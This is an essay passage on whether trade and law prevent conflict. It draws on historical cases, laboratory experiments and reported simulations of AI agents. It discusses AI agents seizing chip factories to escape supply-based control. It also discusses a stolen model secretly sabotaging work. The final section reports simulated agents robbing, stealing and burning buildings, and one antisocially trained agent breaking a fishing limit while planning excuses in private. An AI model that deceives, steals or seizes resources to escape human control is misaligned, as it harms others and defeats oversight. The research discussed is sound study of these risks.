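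Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, thought Copeland had improved the old argument about opportunity cost without replacing it. A state that fights gives up future trade, and its current trade is only a rough guide to how much that is. If it expects its partner to stop trading anyway, it gives up no trade by attacking.

A more serious difficulty is that expectations are hard to observe. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, complain that studies like Copeland's don't trace expectations of trade to objective features of the international system. Without such a link, it is too easy to conclude after any war that the attacker must have been pessimistic about trade. Copeland tries to avoid this by reading what leaders wrote before they decided whether to fight.

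### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan is the case Copeland examines most closely. In the 1930s it bought half of its crude oil from the United States and a quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to the Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). This dependence did not stop Japan from invading China in 1937, and American oil helped fuel the campaign. In 1940 the United States began to require export licences for goods such as fuel oil and scrap iron, and tightened the restrictions step by step.

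In July 1941 Japanese forces occupied southern French Indochina, which put them within reach of the Dutch oil fields. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in American banks, which effectively ended the oil trade. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. The United States would resume sales only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew its forces from China and Indochina, terms that Japan found unacceptable.

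If Japan's oil reserve would last two years, each month of waiting used up about 4 percent of it. Japan was therefore like Fearon's declining side, because its navy would eventually run out of fuel. The government tried three rounds of talks, moved definitively toward war in late November once it was clear that Roosevelt would not give way, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. It also set out to capture the Dutch oil fields, the obvious substitute for American oil.

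Lehmann (2009) argues that American policy toward Britain and the Netherlands had helped to create Japan's dependence on the United States for oil, and that the embargo was deliberate. If so, the United States had gained the power to cut off Japan's oil but could not use it to make Japan retreat.

The case supports Copeland's mechanism, but it does not show that continued trade would have kept the peace. Copeland thinks Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which Roosevelt wanted to prevent because the Soviet Union was already fighting Germany. On this reading, the embargo determined whom Japan attacked, and with more trade Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

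Fordham thinks Japan's domestic politics mattered more than Copeland allows. Assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a leadership so determined to keep Japan a great power that it chose a war many of its members expected to lose. More cautious leaders might have accepted the American terms. Similarly, two AI agents facing the same loss of computing time might behave differently if training had made one of them value staying in operation above almost everything else.

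The Japanese case also suggests a danger in trying to control AI agents by threatening their supplies. Salib and Goldstein proposed a system that would cripple chip production if AIs attacked humans. Such a threat discourages attack only if the AIs believe that chips will keep coming as long as they behave. If they expect humans to cut them off eventually anyway, they have a reason to seize the chip factories first.

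### Copeland's forty cases

Copeland studied 40 crises and wars involving great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 percent of cases. No whole number of cases out of 40 gives that percentage, but 26 out of 30 would. The record is impressive if he read the documents correctly. Shea praised the use of so many case studies. Fordham was less convinced, because Copeland dealt with some cases in a few sentences and never defined a great power. Copeland counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 but not in the Korean War.

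The main weakness is how Copeland chose the cases. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, objected that we can't learn much about the causes of peace by looking mostly at states that failed to keep it. Suppose the attacker had feared losing its trade in 26 of 30 wars. If states had felt that fear only 40 times in two centuries, it would have led to war 65% of the time. If they had felt it 2,600 times, it would have led to war 1% of the time. We couldn't tell which was true by studying only the 30 wars.

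Copeland tried to deal with this by also examining the years before each crisis to see whether tension rose as expectations worsened. But as Fordham noted, those periods all ended in a crisis. They leave out cases such as Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 quarrel over Venezuela's border, where trade may have helped keep the peace. The case studies make it plausible that fear of being cut off from trade can lead to war, but they provide little evidence of how likely that is.

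### Can a conqueror keep what it takes?

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) tested Angell's claim that conquest doesn't pay by studying the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. An occupier may still fail if it lacks the will to do this, leaves too soon, or takes a place with little industry.

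Liberman's evidence counts against Angell on only part of the question. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) calls Liberman's answer firm but heavily qualified, because he claims only that invaders can use captured industry. A profitable occupation doesn't make the war that led to it worthwhile. Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from occupied Europe in the Second World War but ended the war in ruins.

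Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argued that changes in how firms organise production have greatly reduced the gains from conquering the most advanced economies. A firm may design a product in one country, make its parts in several others and assemble it somewhere else, so an invader who takes one factory gets only one step of the process. Skilled work is also hard to seize, as Gartzke argued, because nobody can effectively force a researcher to have good ideas.

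The invented figures below show why the kind of property matters. Each target produces 100 units a year before the attack, and carrying out the attack uses up 60 units.

| Target | Yearly output after capture | Share the attacker can take | Yearly cost of holding it | Years to recover the cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory town | 50 | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| Research firm with human staff | 10 | 40% | 8 | Never |
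| Data centre | 80 | 100% | 5 | Less than 1 |

A factory that makes the most advanced chips seems to fit Brooks's argument. It needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply, along with specialised chemicals and engineers who know how to keep everything running. If an invader captured the factory, it could soon stop working.

A data centre is more like Liberman's factories, and in some ways easier to exploit. It has few workers to repress, and an attacker can erase the victim's programs and run its own. But it needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an attacker that takes it over through software may benefit only briefly if the owner can still switch off the power. Soldiers or robots that hold the building and its power supply could keep it much longer.

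Neither account fits software, because a thief can copy an AI model without conquering anything, and the owner keeps the original. A stolen model may also be more useful than a captured scientist. Gartzke's argument relies on skilled people being able to withhold their best work, but a thief could test and retrain a model until it cooperated. It might still be hard to tell whether the model was secretly sabotaging the work. Brooks and Gartzke may be right about today's advanced economies, but conquest could become profitable again if machines replace the people whose cooperation a conqueror now needs.

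### Control over what others cannot replace

An attacker may not need to conquer anything if it controls a chokepoint, a supplier, route or facility that many others need and cannot quickly replace. Farrell and Newman (2019) observed in *Weaponized interdependence* that networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs handle much of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others or deny them access. Drezner (2020) describes the result in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

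One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send one another payment instructions. A supplier with a hundred equal customers loses only 1 percent of its sales if it cuts one off, while that customer may lose its whole supply. The supplier can therefore demand concessions unrelated to price, even though both sides gain from the trade.

Farrell and Newman found that a state can use a hub this way only if it also has legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. The dependent party can give in, find other trading partners or try to seize the hub. Austria-Hungary lost its hold over Serbia when Serbia found other buyers, and Japan set out to seize the Dutch oil fields.

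Using a chokepoint can also damage the network that gives it value. Britain faced this problem before 1914, when it was the centre of world finance. If it used that position to hurt its enemies, everyone else would have reason to rely on it less.

### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

For decades, German governments hoped that buying Russian gas would make both sides more cautious. In 2021 the European Union bought about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia. Russia still launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

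The largest part of this trade was with customers in the European Union, not with Ukraine, the country Russia attacked. Russia's leaders may have expected Europe's need for gas to weaken its response, which would be an example of Morrow's worry that a state's dependence emboldens its opponents. In the early 1990s, nearly all the gas Russia sold to Europe crossed Ukraine. New pipelines under the Baltic and Black seas later carried much of it around Ukraine, so a war there put less of Russia's income at risk. Thoenig estimates that trade between the two countries did less and less to discourage war, which fits this history. But Russia's leaders also had territorial and political aims, and the timing of the pipelines doesn't show that gas was the deciding factor in the attack.

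Russia then tried to coerce Europe by withholding gas. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 and stopped deliveries through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, at the end of August. European wholesale prices passed €300 per megawatt-hour that month, more than ten times their usual level. European governments continued to support Ukraine, and their countries used less gas and bought liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere. The main effect of the cutoffs was to make Europe less reliant on Russian gas. By 2023 Russia supplied only about 15 percent of the European Union's gas imports, and Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, made its first annual loss in more than two decades.

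### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China each control supplies that the other can't quickly replace. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products.

In April 2025, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would have covered some foreign products with only traces of Chinese rare earths. President Donald Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. In a truce at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for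 a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The United States also loosened some controls on chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not the company's best, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that it could consider licences for such sales case by case.

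This looks like mutual deterrence. Each government had shown that it could hurt the other, and neither escalated further. The case gives some support to the argument that trade keeps the peace, although the governments held back more from fear of losing supplies than from any wish to share in the gains.

The balance may not last, because both countries are working to replace what they buy from each other. If the United States could produce enough magnets before China could make advanced chips, China would lose most of its leverage while the United States kept its own. A country that expected to lose its leverage first would have a reason to use it early, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, since it produces most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. A war there would probably stop the supply for everyone,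 so both countries have a reason to avoid one as long as they both need the chips.

AI agents could also depend on chokepoints, such as a company that rents computing time to thousands of them or a model that many of them run on. An agent with only one supplier would have good reason to keep the peace with it, but the supplier could also use that dependence to control the agent. A second supplier would make the agent harder to control, but the agent would then have less to lose by attacking the first.

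### Trade between enemies

Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine for almost three years of full-scale war. Gazprom paid Ukraine transit fees while Russian troops were attacking the country, and the flow stopped only when the contract expired on 1 January 2025.

In *Trade in War*, Grinberg (2025) examined the commercial policies of major powers in the Crimean War, both world wars and several wars since 1989, and found that states frequently trade with the enemies they are fighting. The Fletcher School's *Trading with the Enemy* reports that she has since applied her argument to data from the war in Ukraine.

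Grinberg told MIT News that governments weigh the risk of strengthening an enemy's army against the income they would lose by refusing to sell. Refusing may also hand the market to neutral competitors for good. Van Heuvelen (2025), in *Hope despite Hostility*, sums up the policy as allowing trade that makes military sense and banning dangerous trade only as far as the economy can bear. A product that would help the enemy only after the war is therefore fairly safe to sell. Banning a product that neutral states would supply anyway does little harm to the enemy.

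If enemies can keep trading, they lose less by fighting than the argument from trade assumes. In the earlier example, the prospect of losing all their trade widened A and B's bargaining range from 20 units to 50. If half the trade continued during a war, the range would be only 35 units wide. Trade would still prevent some wars, but fewer than if fighting ended it entirely.

Whether AI agents would keep trading during a war would depend on what they sell one another. An agent can use computing time in an attack as soon as it receives it, so its enemy would want to stop the sales at once. Two agents that exchange computing time therefore risk losing nearly all their trade if they fight. Agents that exchange weather forecasts might remain each other's customers throughout a war.

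## Experiments and local studies with people and firms

Traders, farmers, smugglers and student volunteers are in some ways more like AI agents than states are. They are small and numerous, and they deal with one another under strong law, weak law or none. Researchers can also run experiments on people that they can't run on states, such as giving some groups a ruler and others none, then counting the thefts. But the stakes in a laboratory are low, since volunteers steal only a few dollars from each other and leave when the session ends.

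### Trading where theft costs nothing

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, built a small economy in which stealing carried no penalty. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) describes the design. Eight people sat at computers for 67 minutes. Each had a field that produced red and blue goods, and a house where goods turned into cash at the end of each period. Half the players were better at making red goods and half at making blue. A player working alone could earn 26 or 30 cents a period, while two who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

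Players had to discover for themselves that they could move goods to other people's houses and take goods out of them. They could discuss almost anything in an open chat room, but they couldn't make threats. They started in pairs, which merged into groups of four and then eight without warning.

Only some groups developed respect for property. Those that did organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and kept their word. In other versions, Kimbrough and colleagues let players protect their goods privately, which made outcomes worse on average.

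Players quickly turned to moral language. In 60 sessions of this and similar experiments, Wilson counted 397 uses of "steal" and its variants, about 50 times the normal rate in American English. But moral appeals did not always work. Neither did appeals to profit, because trade can restrain an agent only if the agent wants what trade provides. In one session, three players begged a fourth to stop taking their goods, offered to supply whatever the thief needed, and pointed out that the thief wasn't making any money. The thief told them it was just a game and kept taking their goods.

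Wilson also describes an experiment based on whaling, in which players hunted circles on a screen. If two players caught the same circle, each got only a quarter of its value, so half was lost. Players in one session soon agreed not to go after a circle that someone else had already hit. Real whalers had similar rules. A ship that harpooned a slow right whale owned it as long as the line held. Sperm whales dive and can drag a boat down, so American whalers let a ship keep a sperm whale that had its marked harpoon in it, even if the line had come loose. AI agents might need different rules for different resources.

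In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues' *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), players could give goods away, try to take them, or resist, which left both sides worse off. Many took goods at first but later switched to giving and receiving in turn, although the instructions had not suggested it. But a bad start can do lasting harm. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson set up three villages that needed long-distance trade to get a good they could not make at home. Groups that had previously lived with unenforced property rights were worse at building the relationships this trade required.

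### Producers, predators and a ruler

*Anarchy in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) tested what difference a ruler makes. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose whether to produce goods or steal them. Producers divided their time between making goods and guarding them. The students could not trade or talk. The instructions called thieves "Type A" players, so the wording did not suggest that stealing was wrong.

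The table gives one student's earnings in a round if the other nine all produce.

| Time producers spend on guarding | If the student steals | If the student produces |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.00 | $6.00 |
| 50% | $7.40 | $3.00 |
| 70% | $2.26 | $1.80 |
| 80% | $0.93 | $1.20 |

If nobody guards anything, ten honest producers earn $6 each, but a single thief can take everything the other nine have made. Theft stops paying only when producers spend 80 percent of their time guarding. Without a ruler, the theory predicts seven thieves earning 60 cents each and three producers who spend 70 percent of their time guarding and earn 41 cents each.

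In other sessions, an eleventh student acted as ruler and set the amount of guarding for all producers before the others chose what to do. The ruler earned the same as a producer. Over the last ten rounds, an average of 7.47 of the ten students stole when there was no ruler, compared with 0.57 when there was one. Producers without a ruler spent too little time guarding, 56 percent on average and only 29 percent in the worst group. Twice in that group, all ten students chose to steal, so there was nothing to take.

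The three rulers worked out that 80 percent guarding was enough. On eight later occasions, one of them lowered it to 70 percent, hoping that the others would keep producing. Each time, between four and eight of the ten turned to theft, even after several rounds of peace.

A ruler roughly doubled what the theory expects people to earn, from an average of 54 cents a round to $1.20. This was still only a fifth of the $6 they could have earned if nobody had stolen or guarded. The rulers could not steal, and nobody could disobey them, so the experiment is good evidence that an honest authority with binding power reduces theft, even without trade.

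If a fight can permanently weaken a rival, people who expect to keep dealing with each other still need a ruler to keep the peace. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested this with opponents who could not make binding agreements about arms and whose fights changed their positions in later rounds. People chose destructive conflict more often as the future became more important. The political scientist Tingley likewise found that people were more likely to go to war when they expected to keep dealing with an opponent who was about to get stronger.

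These results fit the models in which a long future makes war more likely. But *The Costs of Conflict*, which reports a similar experiment with pairs of people, argues that cooperation is more likely when heavier arms do more damage.

### Hindus and Muslims in the old trading ports

Muslim merchants in medieval India had an advantage in shipping across the Indian Ocean, partly because only Muslims could trade in Mecca during the annual pilgrimage. Hindus in the ports supplied much of what the ships carried. Each group needed the other, and neither could easily take over the other's role.

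Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared these medieval ports with other towns in South Asia. Between 1850 and 1950, the ports were about one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, although their populations were more mixed. From 1950 to 1995, they were still about half as prone.

Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the overseas trade two centuries before 1850, so fear of losing that trade can't explain why people did not riot. Jha attributes the difference to norms and local organisations that had grown up to support trade between the two groups. Ports differ from other towns in many ways, so the old trade may not explain all of the difference. But if Jha is right, trade promoted peace more because people built institutions to support it than because they feared losing income.

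Jha thinks only some kinds of trade have this effect. Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which introduces an interview with him, lists three conditions. The groups must provide complementary goods or services, what one group provides must be hard for the other to seize or copy (a rioter could steal a merchant's cloth but not the merchant's contacts in Arabia), and the weaker group must be able to leave or stop producing.

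A weaker group's best threat depends on whether it can move. In Jha's *Trading for peace*, immigrants and other mobile groups can deter violence by threatening to leave. People who can't leave are safer if their work is hard to monitor, because they can hold back some of what they produce.

AI agents could easily fail to meet Jha's conditions. Two copies of the same model compete for the same jobs, a thief can copy a program along with its skills, and an agent that runs on rented hardware may have nowhere else to go. Agents that control different physical resources, such as a power station and a chip factory, fit the conditions better. If machines could do all human work, humans would fit them badly, because they would have nothing useful to withhold and could not leave the Earth.

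### Giving voters a stake in peace

Ownership might make people more willing to compromise even if they never meet anyone on the other side. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2018) randomly gave likely voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets and rewarded them for trading the assets for up to seven weeks. They gave the voters no political messages.

Voters who received assets shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process and became less opposed to concessions for peace. Because Jha and Shayo assigned the assets at random, they could attribute the shift to the assets and not to earlier differences between the groups. Trading seems to have made people pay more attention to what conflict does to an economy. Jha and Shayo found that the shift did not come from a direct financial incentive to vote a particular way.

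Jha and Shayo's findings support the idea that shared ownership can reduce hostility, though they measured votes and attitudes, not violence. Most of the effect might disappear among AI agents that already understood the economic risks of war. Shares in a rival's business would matter to such an agent mainly if attacking the rival meant losing their value.

### Cocaine, coffee and oil

Mexican drug cartels are armed firms that trade on a large scale without courts to enforce their deals. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) asked whether shortages make such a market more violent. Suppose a cartel's route carries 100 kilograms of cocaine at a profit of $10,000 per kilogram, which earns $1 million. If a shortage cuts the load to 80 kilograms but raises the profit to $15,000 per kilogram, the route earns $1.2 million, so rivals have more reason to fight for it.

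Castillo and colleagues tested this with monthly data and found that violence in Mexico rose when seizures in Colombia made cocaine scarce. The effect was larger near the United States border, in places with several cartels, and where the governing party had strong support. They estimated that the fall in Colombian supply could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in violence between 2006 and 2009.

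The totals for the whole period fit this explanation less well than the monthly data. According to the Cato Institute's *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a summary of the research, Colombian supply fell from 522 to 200 metric tons, while the American wholesale price rose from $40 to $68 per pure gram. If traffickers had sold the whole supply in the United States at those prices, their revenue would have fallen from about $21 billion to $14 billion. Much of the cocaine went elsewhere, and the cartels' profits may not have followed American prices, but these figures do not suggest that the trade as a whole became more valuable.

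A market without courts can also be fairly peaceful. The Center for Global Development notes that Morocco and Turkey are major centres of the drug trade but have very low homicide rates. Castillo and Kronick note in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (2020) that traffickers sometimes share profits peacefully. In their model, killing cartel leaders increases violence because the remaining leaders expect short careers and so care less about future profits.

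This seems to contradict McBride and Skaperdas, who found that people fought more when the future mattered more. The results may differ because a new gang soon replaces a defeated one, so winning a war brings little lasting benefit and leaders who care about the future do better by sharing the market.

A price rise can increase or reduce violence, depending on the commodity. In *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) found that violence in Colombia's civil war increased in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, and in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a lower price means lower wages. For example, a farm worker who earns 10 a day would not join an armed group that pays 8, but might join if the farm wage fell to 6. Oil production needs few workers, but a higher oil price brings local governments more money,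 which armed groups can try to take.

Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors. A later comparison across countries, *Civil war and commodity price shocks* (2020), supports only part of it. Falling prices, especially for farm, forest or fishery products, made civil wars more likely to break out, but prices of oil, gas, metals and minerals had no clear effect. So the evidence that good wages reduce violence is stronger than the evidence that valuable resources increase it.

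In an AI economy, if growing demand raised the price of computing, agents might earn more from honest work, but the hardware they ran on would also become more worth stealing. Peace would be most secure where agents earned their income from work that a thief could not take over.

### Protection for sale

If no public authority protects property, agents may form groups or hire guards. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave volunteers a resource they could use to earn money, rob others or defend themselves. Letting the volunteers pool their resources in groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse.

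Bandiera argues that in nineteenth-century Sicily, when one landowner paid the mafia for protection, thieves moved on to the neighbours. This may be one reason why private protection can leave its buyers worse off. Suppose thieves take 100 a year from ten equally rich landowners, or 10 from each. One landowner will pay 9 for protection, but the other nine then lose about 11 each and have even more reason to pay. Once all ten are paying, the mafia can raise the fee to 15, so that together they pay 150 to avoid losing 100. Nobody dares to stop paying, because the only unprotected landowner would attract all the thieves.

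Bandiera's model implies that the mafia profits most where land is divided among many owners. In an official survey from 1881, the mafia was more likely to be active in towns with more divided land, which fits the model. Many small AI agents that bought security separately could face the same problem. Each would pay to make itself a less attractive target than the others, even if a common defence would protect them all for less.

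The English East India Company went further and became a ruler itself. According to the World History Encyclopedia, it received its royal charter on 31 December 1600 and at first only traded, from posts in the Mughal Empire's ports. It went to war with the Mughals in 1686, lost, and had to pay to get its trading rights back. The empire began to break up after 1707. The Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765.

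In a 1769 speech to Parliament quoted by ProMarket, Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, said the Company ruled twenty million people in a country larger than France and Spain combined, collected between five and six million pounds a year, and had an army of fifty thousand men. Its forces eventually grew to more than 250,000.

The East India Company had bought cloth in Bengal for decades, but this trade did not prevent it from conquering the region. The weavers kept working after the conquest, and the Company could now pay for their cloth with Bengal's own taxes. An attacker that can force its supplier to keep working loses little trade by attacking.

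It is unclear whether conquest benefited the Company as a whole. Some of its officers became very rich, but famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and by 1772 the Company needed a loan from the British government to avoid bankruptcy. This fits Fearon's exception for leaders who profit from a war while others bear the losses.

Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call the Company a company-state because its charter gave it powers of war and government. Most trading firms never had such powers, so we can't infer from this case how often traders become conquerors. It does suggest that the balance of force matters more than the amount of trade, because the Company stayed in its trading posts as long as the Mughals could defeat it. Law was also present, since English courts protected the property of the Company's shareholders while its army took over Bengal.

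### Trade and law, apart and together

Trade can survive with very little law, but it often stays simple. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten studied grain traders in Madagascar, who seldom went to the police or the courts except over theft. The traders mostly avoided deals in which the other side could cheat them. *Property rights in a flea market economy* describes a market with few contracts for future delivery and high costs for each deal. Traders trusted people they had dealt with repeatedly, but news about bad customers did not spread widely, so they could not punish cheats as a group, the way the Maghribi traders did.

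This kind of trade is peaceful partly because it gives the parties few chances to betray each other. It is also worth less than trade that relies on long-term contracts, so the parties have less to lose by fighting. AI agents that could not enforce contracts might buy electricity by the minute and never invest in a partner's power station, and so have only weak commercial reasons to keep the peace.

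Law can change behaviour even where nobody enforces it. A land reform in Benin gave formal property rights to villages chosen by lottery. Ten years later, villagers played a game in which they could take money from a stranger without punishment, and people from villages with the reform took about 12 percent less. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Strangers' property* that formal rights taught people to respect the property of strangers, apart from any fear of enforcement. An earlier experiment found that the reform also reduced taking between people from the same village.

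The effect in Benin is modest, and Duffy and Kim's students returned to theft as soon as it became profitable. The results may differ because the villagers had lived with the new rules for a decade, while the students had played for about an hour under a ruler who could only make theft unprofitable. Both studies support the claim that law can reduce theft without relying on trade, but only the Benin study suggests that people may come to accept the law's rules as their own.

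Trade and secure property together have the strongest support. Wilson describes an earlier version of the red and blue economy in which the software made theft impossible. About half of the pairs never discovered that they could trade, but every group of four did, and early in the session. When Kimbrough and colleagues made theft possible, some groups failed. Secure property therefore seems to help people find the gains from trade as well as protect them. But none of these experiments added and removed both trade and law in the same economy, so we can't tell how much of the peace comes from each.

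### What people bring to the experiment

People bring existing habits into laboratory experiments. *Security of Property as a Public Good* reports an experiment with 555 people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Playing in groups of five without collective protection, they stole more than was best for the group, but less than half as much as standard theory predicts for selfish players. People from countries with more trust were more likely to refrain from theft at the start. AI agents would have such habits only if they learned them in training.

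Erik Kimbrough compared people with software in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*. His programs returned favours and made small changes to their behaviour, keeping the ones that raised their earnings. He had adjusted them to behave like people in an economy with protected property. When theft was possible, people in five of six sessions invented trade by "mutual taking", in which each side lets the other take goods in exchange for taking some back. The programs did not develop this convention on their own. When Kimbrough made it available to them, they adopted it and behaved like people again.

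Today's AI agents are far more capable than those programs and can propose a convention in plain language. But the experiment suggests that agents who understand the gains from trade still need someone to invent a workable rule, which even simple agents may then follow.

Human ideas about property might also fail to cover much of what AI agents own. Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson ran an experiment with goods that people could copy without taking them away from anyone. According to Wilson, players in sessions without protection for these goods typed 5,183 words and never used "steal" or its variants. At the rate in his experiments with ordinary goods, they would have used them about twelve times. Buchanan writes in *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) that standards of behaviour vary between communities and that today's ideas of property have not always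 existed.

AI agents that had learned human morality might therefore readily treat taking a processor as theft but have no shared rule against copying a competitor's model, even if the copying drove that competitor out of business.

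## What AI agents do when they can trade, take or break rules

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six AI agents in a world where they needed energy to keep running, and gave them no instructions on how to do business with one another. The researchers ran 24 of these worlds for up to 25 days, half with GPT models and half with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for every call to the model, and shut down permanently at zero. New energy came only from three computer security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

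Energy was scarce, and the average agent in the 12 main worlds lasted only 11 days. Agents there transferred energy to one another 86 times. Of these transfers, 34 went to an agent that could not otherwise have met its next daily energy charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Across all 24 worlds, agents also made 20 loans and eight deals in which one agent voted for another in return for work. They made 54 promises of work, kept 15 and clearly broke two. Many of the others probably never fell due, since a candidate who lost an election had no work to give.

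The agents seem to have shared energy because running out had consequences. In four worlds where agents could keep going with no energy, they made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where they could not. Agents in those four worlds still competed for office and work. In a separate world with no puzzles to solve, agents sent 83 messages and transferred no energy.

These results are good evidence that agents will trade and help each other without being told to. They are very weak evidence about peace, because no agent could steal from or attack another. The closest an agent could come to an attack was leaving a rival without work. In half of the main worlds, an elected agent assigned the puzzles, while in the other half the agents held the same elections but software assigned the puzzles at random. The elected agents took more work for themselves, and energy became more unequal.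 But the longest that any agent went without work was on average 1.5 days shorter than under random assignment.

### Robbery, rulers and punishment

Two years earlier, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had let agents rob each other. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. The standard version had nine agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each agent had some land and ate a unit of food a day. They could farm, offer a trade, give something away or rob. A victim could fight back or concede, and an agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection from other robbers. In all four standard runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler.

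The table gives averages over 85 runs, including some in which Dai and colleagues changed the settings.

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The fall in robbery is large, but the design of the simulation helped to produce it. Agents had instructions to be self-interested. Subordinates could not refuse a superior who robbed them, so some of the fall in resistance was automatic. They could also never leave a superior, so the hierarchy was almost bound to grow. Trade does not seem to have caused the peace. Agents accepted about a third of trade offers before there was a ruler and a slightly smaller share afterwards. When Dai and colleagues limited the model to its more likely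 answers, the agents did nothing but rob and resist.

*MASS* (2026) describes a later simulation with a similar result. Agents put about 23 percent of society's resources into conflict when they had no government, and less than 10 percent once leaders had emerged. The theory being tested predicted 30 to 45 percent without a government, so these agents were somewhat more peaceful than expected.

Agents do not always choose to be under an authority that can punish them. *PAVE* (2026) reports on an experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length joined the group without it and exploited the others. *PAVE* also cites an experiment in which groups of GPT-4 agents that elected a leader survived longer and did better than groups without one.

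Punishment can also backfire. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. Such punishment raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. This is a problem for theories in which traders keep one another honest without a ruler, because those theories assume that punished cheats will behave better.

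Agreements without enforcement are also easy to exploit. *Social Priors* (2026) describes five agents that shared a fishery with an agreed limit of 10 tons each a month. Four ran on an ordinary model and the fifth on a version that researchers had trained to be antisocial. The fifth agent caught 30 tons in the first month and promised to keep to the limit in the next. Its private plans, written before each catch, included the excuses it would give.

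### The same rules with different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents could punch each other, steal computing credits and burn down buildings, although the rules banned all of this. Agents could also add new rules and punish or delete an agent if 70 percent of the vote supported it. The towns began with the same rules and resources and differed only in the models that ran the agents. The number of crimes for Grok comes from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026).

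| Model | Agents left at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Credits given away per agent per day | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0.81 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 1.40 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | – | 180 within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | – | Few |
| All four models together | 3 | 15 | 4.44 | 237 |

Every town had the same written ban on theft and violence, but the ban alone was not enough to keep the peace. The Gemini agents added a dozen articles to their constitution while crimes kept rising. The GPT-5-mini agents were fairly peaceful but died out without ever casting a vote. Agents in the mixed town gave one another more credits than agents in any other town, yet still committed hundreds of crimes. This is weak evidence about trade, because the credits were gifts rather than payments and only three towns had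 a surviving economy to compare.

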